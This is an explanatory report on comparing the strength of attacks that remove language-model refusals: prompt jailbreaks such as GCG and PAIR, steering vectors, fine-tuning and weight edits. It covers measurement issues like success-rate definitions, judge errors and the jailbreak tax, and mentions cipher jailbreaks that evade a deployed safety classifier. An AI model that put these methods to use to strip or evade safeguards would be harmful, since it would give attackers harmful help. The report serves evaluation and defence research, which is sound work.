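# Comparing the Strength of Prompt Attacks, Activation Perturbations, Fine-Tuning Attacks and Weight Edits

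## Four kinds of attack and the units they are measured in

Developers train most public large language models to refuse requests for harmful help. People who want to get around those refusals, or test how well they hold, can intervene in four places: the prompt, the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its training, and its weights (the stored numbers that training produces). Researchers usually report each kind of attack in its own unit, often queries for prompts and training steps for further training.

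If one model withstands 100 queries and another withstands 500 training steps, we can't tell from those two numbers which is more robust. To compare them, we need a common scale, which is a quantity we can compute for different kinds of attack, and a normalization, which is a rule for converting queries or steps into that quantity. Several choices of scale and normalization are reasonable, and they sometimes rank attacks differently.

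### Inside the model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and that list passes through a stack of layers that transform it again and again. The intermediate results are the activations. Much of the arithmetic inside a layer takes one simple form, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write as

$$h_{i+1} = W h_i + b$$

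Here $h_i$ are the input activations and $h_{i+1}$ are the output activations. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ contain weights, also called parameters. Unlike activations, weights stay the same from one input to the next until someone changes them.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the input tokens to a prediction of the next token. A model generates a reply by repeating this for each new token. A backward pass works through the layers in reverse and computes how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. One training step consists of a forward and a backward pass on a batch of examples, followed by a small adjustment of the weights.

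Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then use safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, which is any further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and more fine-tuning can undo it. Because adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a layer's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. The rank $r$ is the inner dimension of that product. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while LoRA at rank 16 trains about 131,000.

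### Where the attacker intervenes

In a prompt attack, the attacker changes only the input text. For example, an attacker adds a string of tokens (a suffix) to a harmful request and varies the suffix until the model answers. Using such a prompt requires only access to an API, the service through which customers send text to a model on the developer's machines. Finding the prompt can require more, because some search methods use a model's weights to compute which token to swap next. Attackers then try the resulting prompt on other models. Researchers often report the success rate within a given number of attempts. The International AI Safety Report (2025), for instance, put skilled attackers' success rate against safeguards at around half, given 10 attempts.

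An activation attack changes the model's activations as it runs, without changing the prompt or the stored weights. The attacker usually adds a steering vector, a fixed direction $v$ multiplied by a chosen magnitude $m$, to the activations at some layer, so that the layer computes $W h_i + b + m v$. If $v$ points away from refusal, a larger $m$ pushes the activations further from refusal. The attacker has to run the model themselves, so in practice they need the full weights.

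Fine-tuning attacks train the model further, for example on a few dozen harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Access to the full weights is enough for this, but attackers don't always need it, because some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models through an API. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which summarizes the early results, reports that one group undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under 200 dollars of computing, and that another removed the protections of a closed model through its fine-tuning API.

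Weight edits change a model's weights directly, without a training run. An attacker might set some weights to zero, or compute the activation direction associated with refusal and remove it from the weight matrices. Only someone with the full weights can do this.

The settings in the table show how little these units have in common. The prompt setting comes from *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025), and the other three come from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

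| Kind of attack | Access needed | Native units | One published setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | API | Queries, suffix length | A suffix of 20 tokens |
| Activations | Full weights | Vector length, layer | A vector of limited length at layer 5 |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning API or full weights | Steps, examples | 16 steps on 64 examples |
| Weight edits | Full weights | Rank, norm (overall size) of the change, number of parameters changed | Removal of 15% of the weights |

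The four kinds overlap more than the table suggests. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so one can describe a finished run by its number of steps or by the size of the weight change. Xu and colleagues point out that a steering vector has the same effect as an edit to $b$, so the same intervention could appear in either row. The kinds differ in where the attacker acts, and therefore in what access the attacker needs.

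### Three things "strong" can mean

"Attack A is stronger than attack B" can mean that A gets the same result with fewer queries, fewer steps, less money or less computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), for example, converts a query budget into the number of arithmetic operations the queries use.

Strength can also mean how much the attack changes the model, measured by vector length, the norm of a weight change or the number of parameters changed. A prompt attack scores zero on any measure of weight change, however well it works.

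Most often, though, people mean how much the attack changes the model's behaviour. The common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack worked. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rank attacks by a related, graded score. They tried 40 settings of each attack on each of 21 open models and kept the most harmful result that left the model's general ability mostly intact. A form of fine-tuning that builds jailbreaks (prompts that get past refusal) into the training data ranked first for 14 of the 21 models. The ranking accounts for the resources an attack needs only by giving each attack the same number of trials, and it doesn't account for the size of the change each attack makes.

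An edit can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) give a harmless example in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They set a few individual "super weights" to zero in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion weights, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by a factor of 3,663. Measured by the number of parameters changed, that edit is about as weak as an edit can be, but its effect on the model's text is enormous. It would still be a poor attack on refusal, because a model that can barely predict text can give little harmful help. The size of the weights alone doesn't explain the effect, since zeroing the largest-magnitude weights in five other models had no measurable effect.

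The same researchers also held the parameter count fixed. When they trained only 4,096 super weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from about 61% to 26%, roughly the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised it to 64%. Changing the same number of parameters can therefore have very different effects. Conversely, *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) describes five edits that differed substantially in size but all succeeded completely. Each was meant to plant a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, in a small network that is not a language model.

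Size is a useful measure within a single method, where a stronger edit usually changes behaviour more but also does more collateral damage. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) plots this trade-off for defensive edits. Size is less reliable for comparing one method with another.

The native units also measure different kinds of things. Queries and training steps measure the attacker's effort, while vector length, rank and norm measure the size of a change to the model's activations or weights. No conversion factor can make "100 queries" comparable with "a vector of length 8" until the person comparing them decides whether to measure effort or size of change.

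### What a scale must support

The properties a scale needs depend on the claim it is used to support. The standard vocabulary for describing scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted them by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information.

An ordinal scale gives only order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, a mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4, but that doesn't mean it is twice as hard. Any other numbers in the same order would give the same information. An ordinal scale is enough to say that fine-tuning is a stronger attack on this model than prompting.

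On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is set by convention. Celsius is an interval scale, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* explains. Calling one attack "twice as strong" as another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero and whose numbers can be changed only by multiplying them by a constant, as in converting inches to feet.

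Stevens's leading example of a ratio scale is counting, and queries, steps and parameters are all counts. Two hundred queries are twice as many as one hundred, and they cost twice as much if each has the same price. But a model that takes twice as many queries to break isn't necessarily twice as robust. The count is only an indicator of robustness, and on its own it probably supports no more than a ranking. Success rates have a similar problem. Going from 40% to 80% doubles the rate but multiplies the odds of success by six (from 2:3 to 4:1), so an attack can be twice or six times as strong depending on whether one compares rates or odds.

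Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme since it appeared, especially as a rulebook for which statistics are permissible. Velleman and Wilkinson argue against it in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. This report uses the scheme only to check whether a claim like "twice as strong" stays true after a harmless change of units, which doesn't depend on that dispute.

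Another use is matching, which aims to find an exchange rate between attacks, such as how many queries affect a given model as much as 16 training steps. Psychologists do something similar in cross-modality matching, where people adjust the brightness of a light, for example, until it seems as intense as a given sound. Such matches are easy to collect, but it is hard to show that they reflect one underlying scale. *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness* describes the traditional check, in which researchers measure how loudness and brightness each grow with the physical stimulus, use those two curves to predict the matches, and compare the predictions with the matches people make. A minimal version for attacks would be that if 50 queries match a certain steering strength, and that steering strength matches 10 training steps, then 50 queries should match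 10 steps when tested directly. If they don't, the exchange rates do not come from a single scale.

Some comparisons between attacks don't require converting their units. *Sensory translation between audition and vision* discusses an old point from measurement, that we can compare a ratio of masses with a ratio of lengths even though we can't compare grams with centimetres. Similarly, if a defence multiplies the queries a prompt attacker needs by ten and the training steps a fine-tuning attacker needs by only 1.5, it has increased the prompt attacker's effort by the larger factor. We can conclude this without knowing how many training steps a query is worth, but it doesn't tell us which attack now takes less effort.

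### Who needs the comparison

A comparison across kinds of attack is most urgent for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall an open one. The developer also loses the ability to monitor use or impose a fix. An attacker with the weights can choose among all four kinds of attack, so the developer has to know which takes the fewest resources. Few developers seem able to make that comparison. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation practices they consider proportionate to the risk. One family met all four, and most met none.

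Evaluators of closed models have a less obvious reason to compare attacks. Nobody can try every prompt, so prompt testing only gives a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually elicits at least as much bad behavior as the best prompt attack. They propose testing models with attacks on activations and weights, much as structural engineers test for loads beyond those they expect. An evaluator who relies on this has to say how much fine-tuning matches a given amount of prompting. With too little fine-tuning, the result may not be an upper bound on what prompts can elicit, and with too much, the attacker may be teaching the model something new rather than uncovering what was already there.

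Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences against tampering often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. These results are not comparable even though both are measured in steps, partly because a step is not a fixed amount of training. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a step covered 8 to 64 examples, and a single 64-example step restored much of the knowledge that six of eight "unlearning" methods had suppressed. To compare "robust to 500 steps" even with another fine-tuning result, let alone with a number of queries, a reader needs at least the batch size, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the training data and how hard the testers searched for better settings.

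## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Success rates of 89% and 31% may not show which of two attacks is stronger, because the numbers may measure different things. One tester may have allowed hundreds of tries per request and the other a single try. One may have counted every reply that wasn't a refusal, while the other counted only correct answers. Dividing each rate by the resources the attack used, or by the size of the change to the model, doesn't solve the problem, because the rates would still be based on different definitions of success.

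### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people who compare attack success rates often compare different quantities. They use the statistical distinction between an estimate, which is the number a test produces, and an estimand, which is the exact quantity the tester wants to know. In their analogy, a drug trial compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. A higher rate for the new drug wouldn't be evidence that it was better, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the problem.

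In their framework, four choices determine the estimand. The success criterion, $s$, classifies each reply to a request as a success or a failure. The distribution of requests determines which harmful requests the result applies to. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and can use, such as whether they can develop the attack on the target model itself. The aggregation rule turns several attempts at one request into a single verdict, for example by counting the request as a success if any attempt worked.

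A tester can't apply the success criterion $s$ perfectly or try every request, so they use a judge (a person, a simple program or another language model) in place of $s$ and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution. To compare two success rates, the two estimands must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each measured rate must be a good estimate of its estimand (measurement validity).

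The choice of requests alone can make a measure of attack success invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Ten of them concern political activities, which OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one of the ten, would be borderline for seven, and would not violate it for two. Several requests are only questions about whether the model can do something, so a harmless "yes" could count as a successful attack. In the earlier study, models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any attack, and the mildness of the requests probably explains much of this compliance.

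### One output against any of 392

Their main case is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a prompt attack that searches for a suffix to add to the request. Generation Exploitation (GE) leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. GE's inventors reported success rates of 0.89 for GE and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that GE was more effective.

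For GCG, they ran 500 search steps on each request and then generated one output with the final suffix. For GE, they drew 8 outputs from each of 49 sampling settings, for 392 outputs per request. A scoring model picked the most promising output, and the judge evaluated only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the scoring model picks almost as well as the judge would. The GE figure is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 outputs succeeds, while the GCG figure is the share for which the only output succeeds.

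To see how much this matters, take a request that the model answers harmfully only 1% of the time. The chance that one output fails is 0.99, so the chance that 392 independent outputs all fail is $0.99^{392}$, or about 0.02. In general, if $p$ is the chance of success on one output and $K$ is the number of outputs,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K, \qquad 1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

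The same request would almost always count as a failure in the GCG test and a success in the GE test. A fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the GE experiment with 100 requests, drawing 49 outputs from every setting, to test whether the settings themselves matter. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single output stayed near 0.2 in every setting except the highest temperatures, but the rate at which at least one of the 49 outputs succeeded rose with temperature.

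These two results are compatible because the average success rate can stay the same while successes spread over more requests. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. Both rates are then 20%. If it instead complies with each of the 100 requests one time in five, the single-output rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is above 99.9%. The real shift was milder. At higher temperatures the chance of success fell for many requests, but more requests moved from practically zero to slightly above it, and 49 tries are enough to turn many of those into successes. (On the smaller 7B model the single-output rate did rise more clearly with temperature, so the settings aren't always irrelevant.)

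This suggests comparing any attack that gets many tries with sending the unmodified request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues did the latter with the 160 requests on Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 outputs per request at temperature 2.0, at least one output succeeded for 83% of requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model, also with about 50 tries, and less than 60% for most of its other jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that 83% and 88% aren't directly comparable because they used a different judge, though they expect the two judges to mostly agree. The requests were also mild, which probably helped resampling. Still, an attack that gets $K$ tries should have to beat $K$ tries with no attack, and plotting success against budget would show where it starts to do so.

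Whether it makes sense to count an attack as successful if any of 392 replies succeeds depends on the attacker. Someone who wants working code can run all 392 versions and keep the one that works. But an attacker who wants advice they can't check has to pick one reply, and the others are of little use without a good way to choose. The relevant measure for that attacker is the success rate of the reply they would pick.

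### One attack for every request, or one for each

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker builds one and uses it on every request, or builds a new one each time. Researchers call the first kind universal. Let $x$ be a request, $a$ an attack from a set $A$ of candidates, and $f_a(x)$ the model's reply to $x$ under that attack. The main estimands are then:

| What the tester reports | Formula |
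|---|---|
| Success of one attack on one output | $\Pr_x[s(f_a(x))=1]$ |
| Success on any of $K$ outputs | $\Pr_x[\max_{k\le K} s(f_a(x)_k)=1]$ |
| Success with the best attack for each request | $\Pr_x[\max_{a\in A} s(f_a(x))=1]$ |
| Success with the best single attack for all requests | $\max_{a\in A}\Pr_x[s(f_a(x))=1]$ |

The last two formulas differ only in the position of the maximum, but they can give very different success rates. If each of ten prompt templates works on a different tenth of the requests, the best single template succeeds on 10% of requests, while choosing the best template for each request succeeds on 100%. Researchers have published both quantities under the name "Top-1". Both also tend to grow with the number of candidates in $A$, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester reports that number.

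Testers also differ in whether they score an attack on the same requests they used to build it. If they do, the success rate can overstate how well the attack would work on new requests.

Fine-tuning is normally universal, since the attacker trains the model once and then asks it whatever they like. Most steering vectors and weight edits are universal too, but GCG usually builds a separate suffix for each request. Comparing fine-tuning with GCG in its usual form therefore means comparing one attack for all requests with hundreds of tailored ones, which makes GCG look better on success but worse on effort.

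Che and colleagues avoided this mismatch by making all their attacks universal, including the prompts, though for a slightly different reason. They tested models on multiple-choice questions, where a prompt tailored to one question might make the model print the right letter whether or not it knows the answer. A single prompt can't raise accuracy across many questions this way, because the right letter changes from question to question.

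### What fine-tuning and weight edits add

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their framework to prompting, noting that attacks through weights or fine-tuning APIs need a different setup. In their framework, the attacker changes the prompt or the sampling settings of a fixed model, whereas fine-tuning produces a different model.

The formulas above still make sense if $a$ can also stand for a steering vector or a changed set of weights. But the tester then has to fix several things that don't come up with prompts:

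- What the attacker trained on, and how close it is to the test requests, since training on similar questions can teach a model something new.
- How the tester chose the settings. Each result that Hossain and colleagues report, for example, is a "best single attack" with 40 candidate settings. The score they used to pick the winner is also the score they report, so it is probably a little too high.
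- How many outputs the tester drew from the changed model. An attacker can resample a fine-tuned model just as easily as an untouched one, so one output from a fine-tuned model shouldn't stand next to the best of 392 from a prompted one.
- How much general ability the changed model must keep. A prompt leaves the model as it was for the next user, while a bad edit can ruin it.

The ability requirement changes rankings more than one might expect, but it depends on measuring success properly, and judges make mistakes.

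### When the judge is wrong

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes. For a test with one output per request, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

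Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct two equally safe systems with different measured success rates. Both have a true success rate of 0.5. On system A, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the measured rate is $0.38+0.08=0.46$. On system B, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, which gives $0.45+0.15=0.60$. A reader would conclude that B is easier to attack, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, since it's 80% on both systems.

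If the tester knows the error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Both systems then come out at 0.5. But the tester needs separate error rates for each model and each attack, and therefore human labels for each.

The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on a GPT model scored the same attack at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

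*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger audit, which checked four widely used judges against 6,642 human labels on outputs from four open models under five attacks. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Averaging several judges didn't fix this, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

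The "coin flip" in the title probably overstates how unreliable judges are in general. People labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But a reported success rate counts exactly these flagged outputs, so the result is still a problem for anyone comparing attacks.

False positives inflate the measured success rate most for attacks that rely on many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and these errors are independent, an attack that makes 392 tries per request will appear to succeed on 98% of requests even if the model never complies. Best-of-N, an attack that samples many slightly altered copies of a request, made up to 10,000 tries per request in the audit. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks before a correction for false positives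 and the lowest after it.

That correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. With one output per request, the product equals $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha$, so the correction removes false positives but still leaves out successful attacks that the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first, as is usual.

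This problem especially affects comparisons across kinds of attack. A steered or pruned model may produce garbled text unlike anything in the judge's training data. Even changing the sampling settings can cause trouble. In tests of GE, the judge flagged replies containing only special tokens, which had to be filtered out. A tester who uses one judge for prompts, steering and fine-tuning needs to check it against human labels on outputs from all three.

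### Complying or knowing

A judge can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers marked a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when the instructions in it would have failed. That definition is reasonable for measuring whether the model refuses, but it isn't enough to measure how much the attacker gained.

The difference matters most for defences other than refusal, such as unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from the model. An unlearned model may answer a question about dangerous biology but get it wrong, so an attack succeeds only if it restores the knowledge. Che and colleagues therefore used two measures. For models trained to refuse, they scored how fully the model complied with harmful requests. For unlearned models, they measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about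 biology with potential for misuse.

Compliance rate and multiple-choice accuracy have different zero points. A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of 0%, but a model that knows nothing about biology still gets about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. For attacks on unlearning, the share of the lost accuracy that the attack recovers is therefore more informative than the raw accuracy afterward. If unlearning lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and an attack raises it to 0.66, the attack has recovered 0.40 of the lost 0.44, or about 91%.

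### The most tamper-resistant model

Those figures come from one of eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues applied to Llama 3 8B Instruct. To find out which method worked best before any attack, they computed an unlearning score. For an original model $M$ and an unlearned version $M'$, it is

$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M')=\frac{[S_{\text{WMDP}}(M)-S_{\text{WMDP}}(M')]-[S_{\text{utility}}(M)-S_{\text{utility}}(M')]}{S_{\text{WMDP}}(M)-S_{\text{WMDP}}(\text{rand})}.$$

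The first bracket is the drop in accuracy on the dangerous questions, which should be large. The second is the drop in utility, or how well the model does ordinary tasks, which should be small. The denominator is the drop in accuracy that would bring the model down to random guessing, which is the most unlearning could aim for. A score of 1 means the model guesses at random on the dangerous questions and has lost no utility. The original model scores 0.

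Utility is a weighted average of scores on three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, both multiple-choice, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, which has long written answers, counts for half because it is the only one that measures fluency. In the table, the utility column shows this average, calculated from the published test scores, and the next two columns show accuracy on the dangerous questions before and after the most effective tampering attack.

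| Method | Utility | WMDP-Bio accuracy | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RR | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
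| PB&J | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) does best when methods are judged by accuracy after tampering, partly because it left little of the model working. The best attack raised its accuracy only to 0.36, while every other method ended at 0.57 or above. TAR also has the lowest unlearning score, 0.09, because the model can barely write. Its MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12. The drop in accuracy is $0.70-0.28=0.42$ and the drop in utility is $0.65-0.27=0.38$, so the unlearning score is $(0.42-0.38)/0.45\approx 0.09$.

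RR (representation rerouting) has the highest unlearning score, 0.96. It lost almost no utility. Its accuracy on the dangerous questions was close to guessing before any attack, but the best tampering attack raised it back to 0.66. The unlearning score doesn't take attacks into account, so a method can have a near-perfect score and almost no resistance to tampering.

The score also depends on the weight given to each utility test. If MMLU were the only one, TAR's score would be $(0.42-0.10)/0.45$, or about 0.71. TAR would still come last of the eight, but by a small margin, and it would not be considered a failure. The conclusion that TAR ruins the model therefore depends mostly on the fluency test. Giving fluency that much influence seems right for a chat model, but an evaluator should disclose it, because the weights are a choice.

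A simpler approach is to compare resistance only among models with similar utility. Six of the eight methods have a utility between 0.59 and 0.65. Of these, RMU resists tampering best, at 0.57, while RR, which has the best unlearning score, is fifth, at 0.66. But RMU also has the lowest utility of the six, so part of its small lead could again reflect lost ability.

### Holding utility equal

Hossain and colleagues similarly count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by no more than 10% of its starting value. Without that cap, the search for the most harmful settings sometimes severely damaged the model's capabilities. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when they fine-tuned it purely to maximize its harmfulness score. Loosening the cap from 10% to 20% raised the harmfulness scores, sharply for some of the smaller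 models, so a success rate measured under a cap should be reported with that cap.

MMLU-Pro is only a proxy for general ability, though apparently a decent one. When scores on it fell by at least 10%, scores on four other ability tests did too in 79% to 89% of cases. The cap is tight relative to the noise. With 560 questions, the standard error for a model that gets 45% right is about 2 percentage points, and a 10% relative drop is only 4.5 points.

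The cap doesn't account for ability a model lost to the defence, because each model's limit is relative to its own score before the attack. The version of TAR that they tested, which trains a model to keep refusing, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But before any attack it scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the gap came from formatting, since the model failed to give the required letter in 22% of its replies, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 0.24. An attacker who keeps 90% of that model's ability still has a weak model, so the lower harmfulness score is not clear evidence that the defence works.

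To compare attacks and defences fairly, a tester therefore needs to set the same minimum final utility for all models or plot harmfulness against utility for each one. A tester who wants a single number could instead convert utility to log-odds.

### How good the answers are

Prompt attacks can make a model's answers worse, even though they don't damage the stored model. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect without grading dangerous instructions. They took mathematics and biology questions with known answers and used an instruction or fine-tuning to make models refuse them. They then attacked the models to bypass the refusals and checked whether the answers were as good as before.

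They separate two quantities. The success rate is the share of questions on which the attack gets a reply that isn't a refusal. The utility of the attack, $\mathrm{JailUtil}$, is the share of those replies that are correct. If $\mathrm{BaseUtil}$ is the accuracy of the original model, which never learned to refuse, the jailbreak tax is

$$\mathrm{JTax}=\frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil}-\mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}.$$

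A tax of 0 means the answers are as good as before, and a tax of 1 means none of them are right.

The tax varied greatly and had no clear relation to the success rate. Some attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, had the largest tax, cutting accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 91%. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly, as did many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. However, many-shot jailbreaking rarely worked on the biology questions.

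Ranking attacks by correct answers can therefore reverse a ranking by success rate. An attack with 90% success and a 90% tax gets only 9% as many correct answers as the original model would give. One with 20% success and no tax gets 20%. (This assumes that the questions on which an attack works are no easier than the rest. An attack that only got through on easy questions would seem to have a lower tax than it really does.)

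The tax from fine-tuning depends on what the attacker trains on and selects for. Nikolić and colleagues found a near-zero tax when they fine-tuned on ordinary questions with good answers. In the test where Qwen3-8B collapsed, Hossain and colleagues picked whichever settings gave the highest harmfulness score.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was no lower for larger models, at least among versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its baseline accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%.

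The disagreement may come largely from the choice of attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the request in a cipher that the model must decode before it can answer. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts and found that Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. PAIR's rewriting, by contrast, may lose or distort part of the question, which a more capable target can't restore. The two teams also estimated different quantities. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, which lowers the measured tax.

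Zhu and colleagues also compared each jailbreak's tax with how often it got past Anthropic's deployed safety classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful exchanges. Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past it, whether their tax was high or low. Some elaborate ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest attack, an automated search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. So an evaluator can't assume that a prompt attack that beats good safeguards will leave the attacker with a worse model than fine-tuning would.

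The loss still depends on the kind of task. Across all the Claude models, it averaged 12.0% on WMDP-Bio, which mostly tests recall, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, where the model has to work through many steps by itself, a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. Measuring the loss on multiple-choice questions could therefore make a prompt attack look nearly as useful as fine-tuning when it is much worse on the longer task the attacker cares about.

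## Counting calls and computation

Once testers have decided what counts as success, they can compare how much effort each attack takes. One common measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Another is the number of target calls, the responses generated by the model under attack. Researchers developed both measures for prompt attacks, and they disagree about whether a single number can represent an attacker's effort.

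### From queries to FLOPs

*Risk Under Pressure* takes its approach from cryptography, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the computation an adversary needs to break it. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another only on the tenth. With a budget of ten queries, both count as broken, although the second took ten times as many attempts.

To convert queries into computation, the paper uses a standard approximation. When a model with $N$ parameters processes $L$ tokens, a forward pass costs

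$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL,$$

because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass costs about twice as much. An 8-billion-parameter (8B) model that writes 250 tokens therefore uses about $2 \times 8\cdot10^9 \times 250 = 4\cdot10^{12}$ FLOPs, or 4 TFLOPs.

The experiments cover three prompt attacks. The simplest wraps the request in ready-made templates, chosen at random. The other two are PAIR, with a 7B attacker model that rewrites the request, and GCG. If $N_M$, $N_J$ and $N_A$ are the sizes of the target, the judge and the attacker model, one step of each attack costs

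$$\begin{aligned}
c_{\text{templates}} &= 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J \\
c_{\text{PAIR}} &= c_{\text{templates}} + 2N_A L_A \\
c_{\text{GCG}} &= c_{\text{templates}} + (128+3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's reply, $L_J$ the length of the judge's input, $L_A$ the length of the text the attacker model handles, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ the length of the request plus its suffix. GCG takes a lot of compute because each step runs 128 candidate suffixes through the target. The 3 is made up of 2 for one backward pass and 1 for GCG's extra bookkeeping. Replacing the 3 with 2 or 4 changes the compute per step by about 1% on large models.

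A risk-compute curve then plots the share of requests broken within a given number of steps (up to ten) against the average FLOPs used per request by that point. An attack stops at its first success, so easy requests add little to the average. The main summary number is the compute to 50% risk, $C_{@0.5}$, the average FLOPs used per request at the smallest budget where the attack breaks half of them. About half the requests are still unbroken at that point, so the compute per broken request is roughly twice $C_{@0.5}$. If an attack never breaks half the requests, $C_{@0.5}$ is infinite.

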